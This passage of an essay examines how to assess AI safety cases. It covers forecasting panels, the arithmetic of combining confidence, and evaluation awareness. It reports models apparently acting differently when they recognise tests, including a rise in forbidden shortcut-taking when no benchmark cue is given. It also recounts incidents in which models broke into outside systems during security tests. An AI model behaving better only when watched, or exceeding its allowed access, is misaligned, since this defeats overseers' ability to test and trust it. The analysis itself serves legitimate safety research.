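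Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. Its probabilities matched the frequency of events better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyber case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, and gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When they repeated the process ten times, the results varied by only a few percentage points.

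The method is valued because other people can reproduce it. But copies of one model probably share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Seven very different defeaters, ranging from attackers having better data to managers being reluctant to shut the system down, also received suspiciously similar probabilities. The panel may have rated all of them plausible without being able to distinguish which were more likely. Newer models might do better, but they would need to be tested on questions about safety cases, not only on general forecasts.

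Combining the probabilities was even harder. The argument about the seven days is only a small part of the full case, but it needs seven numbers: three for the evidence, three for the side-claims about that evidence and one for the side-claim that links the stages. With invented values between 0.6 and 0.9, multiplying them gives an overall confidence of about 17 per cent, and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. To reach 95 per cent by either rule, each number would have to be about 99.3 per cent.

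The difficulty remains under Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, which also multiplies the probabilities of stages that must happen in sequence. Here the developer has to detect the attack, revise the case and then shut the system down. The product may be somewhat too low, because a quick revision could make up for late detection, but high confidence in each stage would still be hard to justify.

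Barrett and colleagues found a problem with the rule that developers may accept a residual doubt only after assessing its risk. The case relies on monitoring because nobody can predict new kinds of attack. If someone doubts that the monitoring will notice such an attack, the developers have to assess the risk from an attack they cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can withstand unforeseen attacks. They also think a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic aim than a trusted number.

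### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers' published risk assessments mostly use words instead of numbers. The news site Help Net Security reported that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The site also reported that the model suggested more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

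A simplified version of the argument from tests shows what kind of doubt this raises:

- In tests, the model rarely behaves dangerously.
- In real use, the model behaves as it does in tests.
- Therefore, in real use, the model rarely behaves dangerously.

The conclusion follows from the premises even if the model recognises every test. In that case, however, the second premise, which connects what was measured with something useful, becomes doubtful. This doubt is epistemic because settling it requires finding out how the model behaves when it has no sign that it is in a test, which rereading the argument cannot show.

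*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined evidence that Anthropic had published. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model treated a situation as a test. A judge concluded that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 35 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, not even whether it became better or worse.

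The percentage alone does not show how misleading the tests are. Suppose dangerous behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of all transcripts, but never in the 43 per cent where the model's choice depended on treating the situation as a test. The rate in the other 57 per cent is about 1.75 per cent, so the overall figure is too low by a factor of less than two. The error could be far larger if the model recognises most of the tests that give it an opportunity to do serious harm. Few of the remaining transcripts would contain such an opportunity, so good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has one.

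A small experiment suggests that the effect can be considerable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test designed to tempt models into cheating, run with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares an Anthropic system card with Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from one artificial environment, but it does measure the direction and size of the change, which cheema found missing.

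In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after Anthropic had disclosed several incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online.

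Anthropic's first search for these incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. The false premise about the test environment and the incomplete list of incidents are both epistemic problems, and better reasoning from the original information would not have revealed either of them.

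Tests before release may also be too short. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using it under monitoring. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and continued monitoring. This approach resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to certify aircraft in stages, but it gives less protection if a single early failure could be catastrophic.

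Outside reviews help only with the questions they cover. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, not its alignment. It had access to a snapshot of the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately favourable about the August report, assuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. That assumption also concerns the evidence, since checking the argument would not reveal an omitted result.

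A reviewer could first check the step from Anthropic's four lines of argument to "very unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means a probability of 0.2 and "somewhat unlikely" means 0.3. If the four lines are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies the doubts and gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.004. If the same mistake could undermine all four, the result may be little lower than 0.2. Multiplying without a reason to assume independence would be an error of logic, but whether the lines are independent is an epistemic question. For example, a model's ability to recognise tests could make the alignment assessment misleading, and could also weaken the argument from earlier models if Anthropic had judged those models by similar tests.
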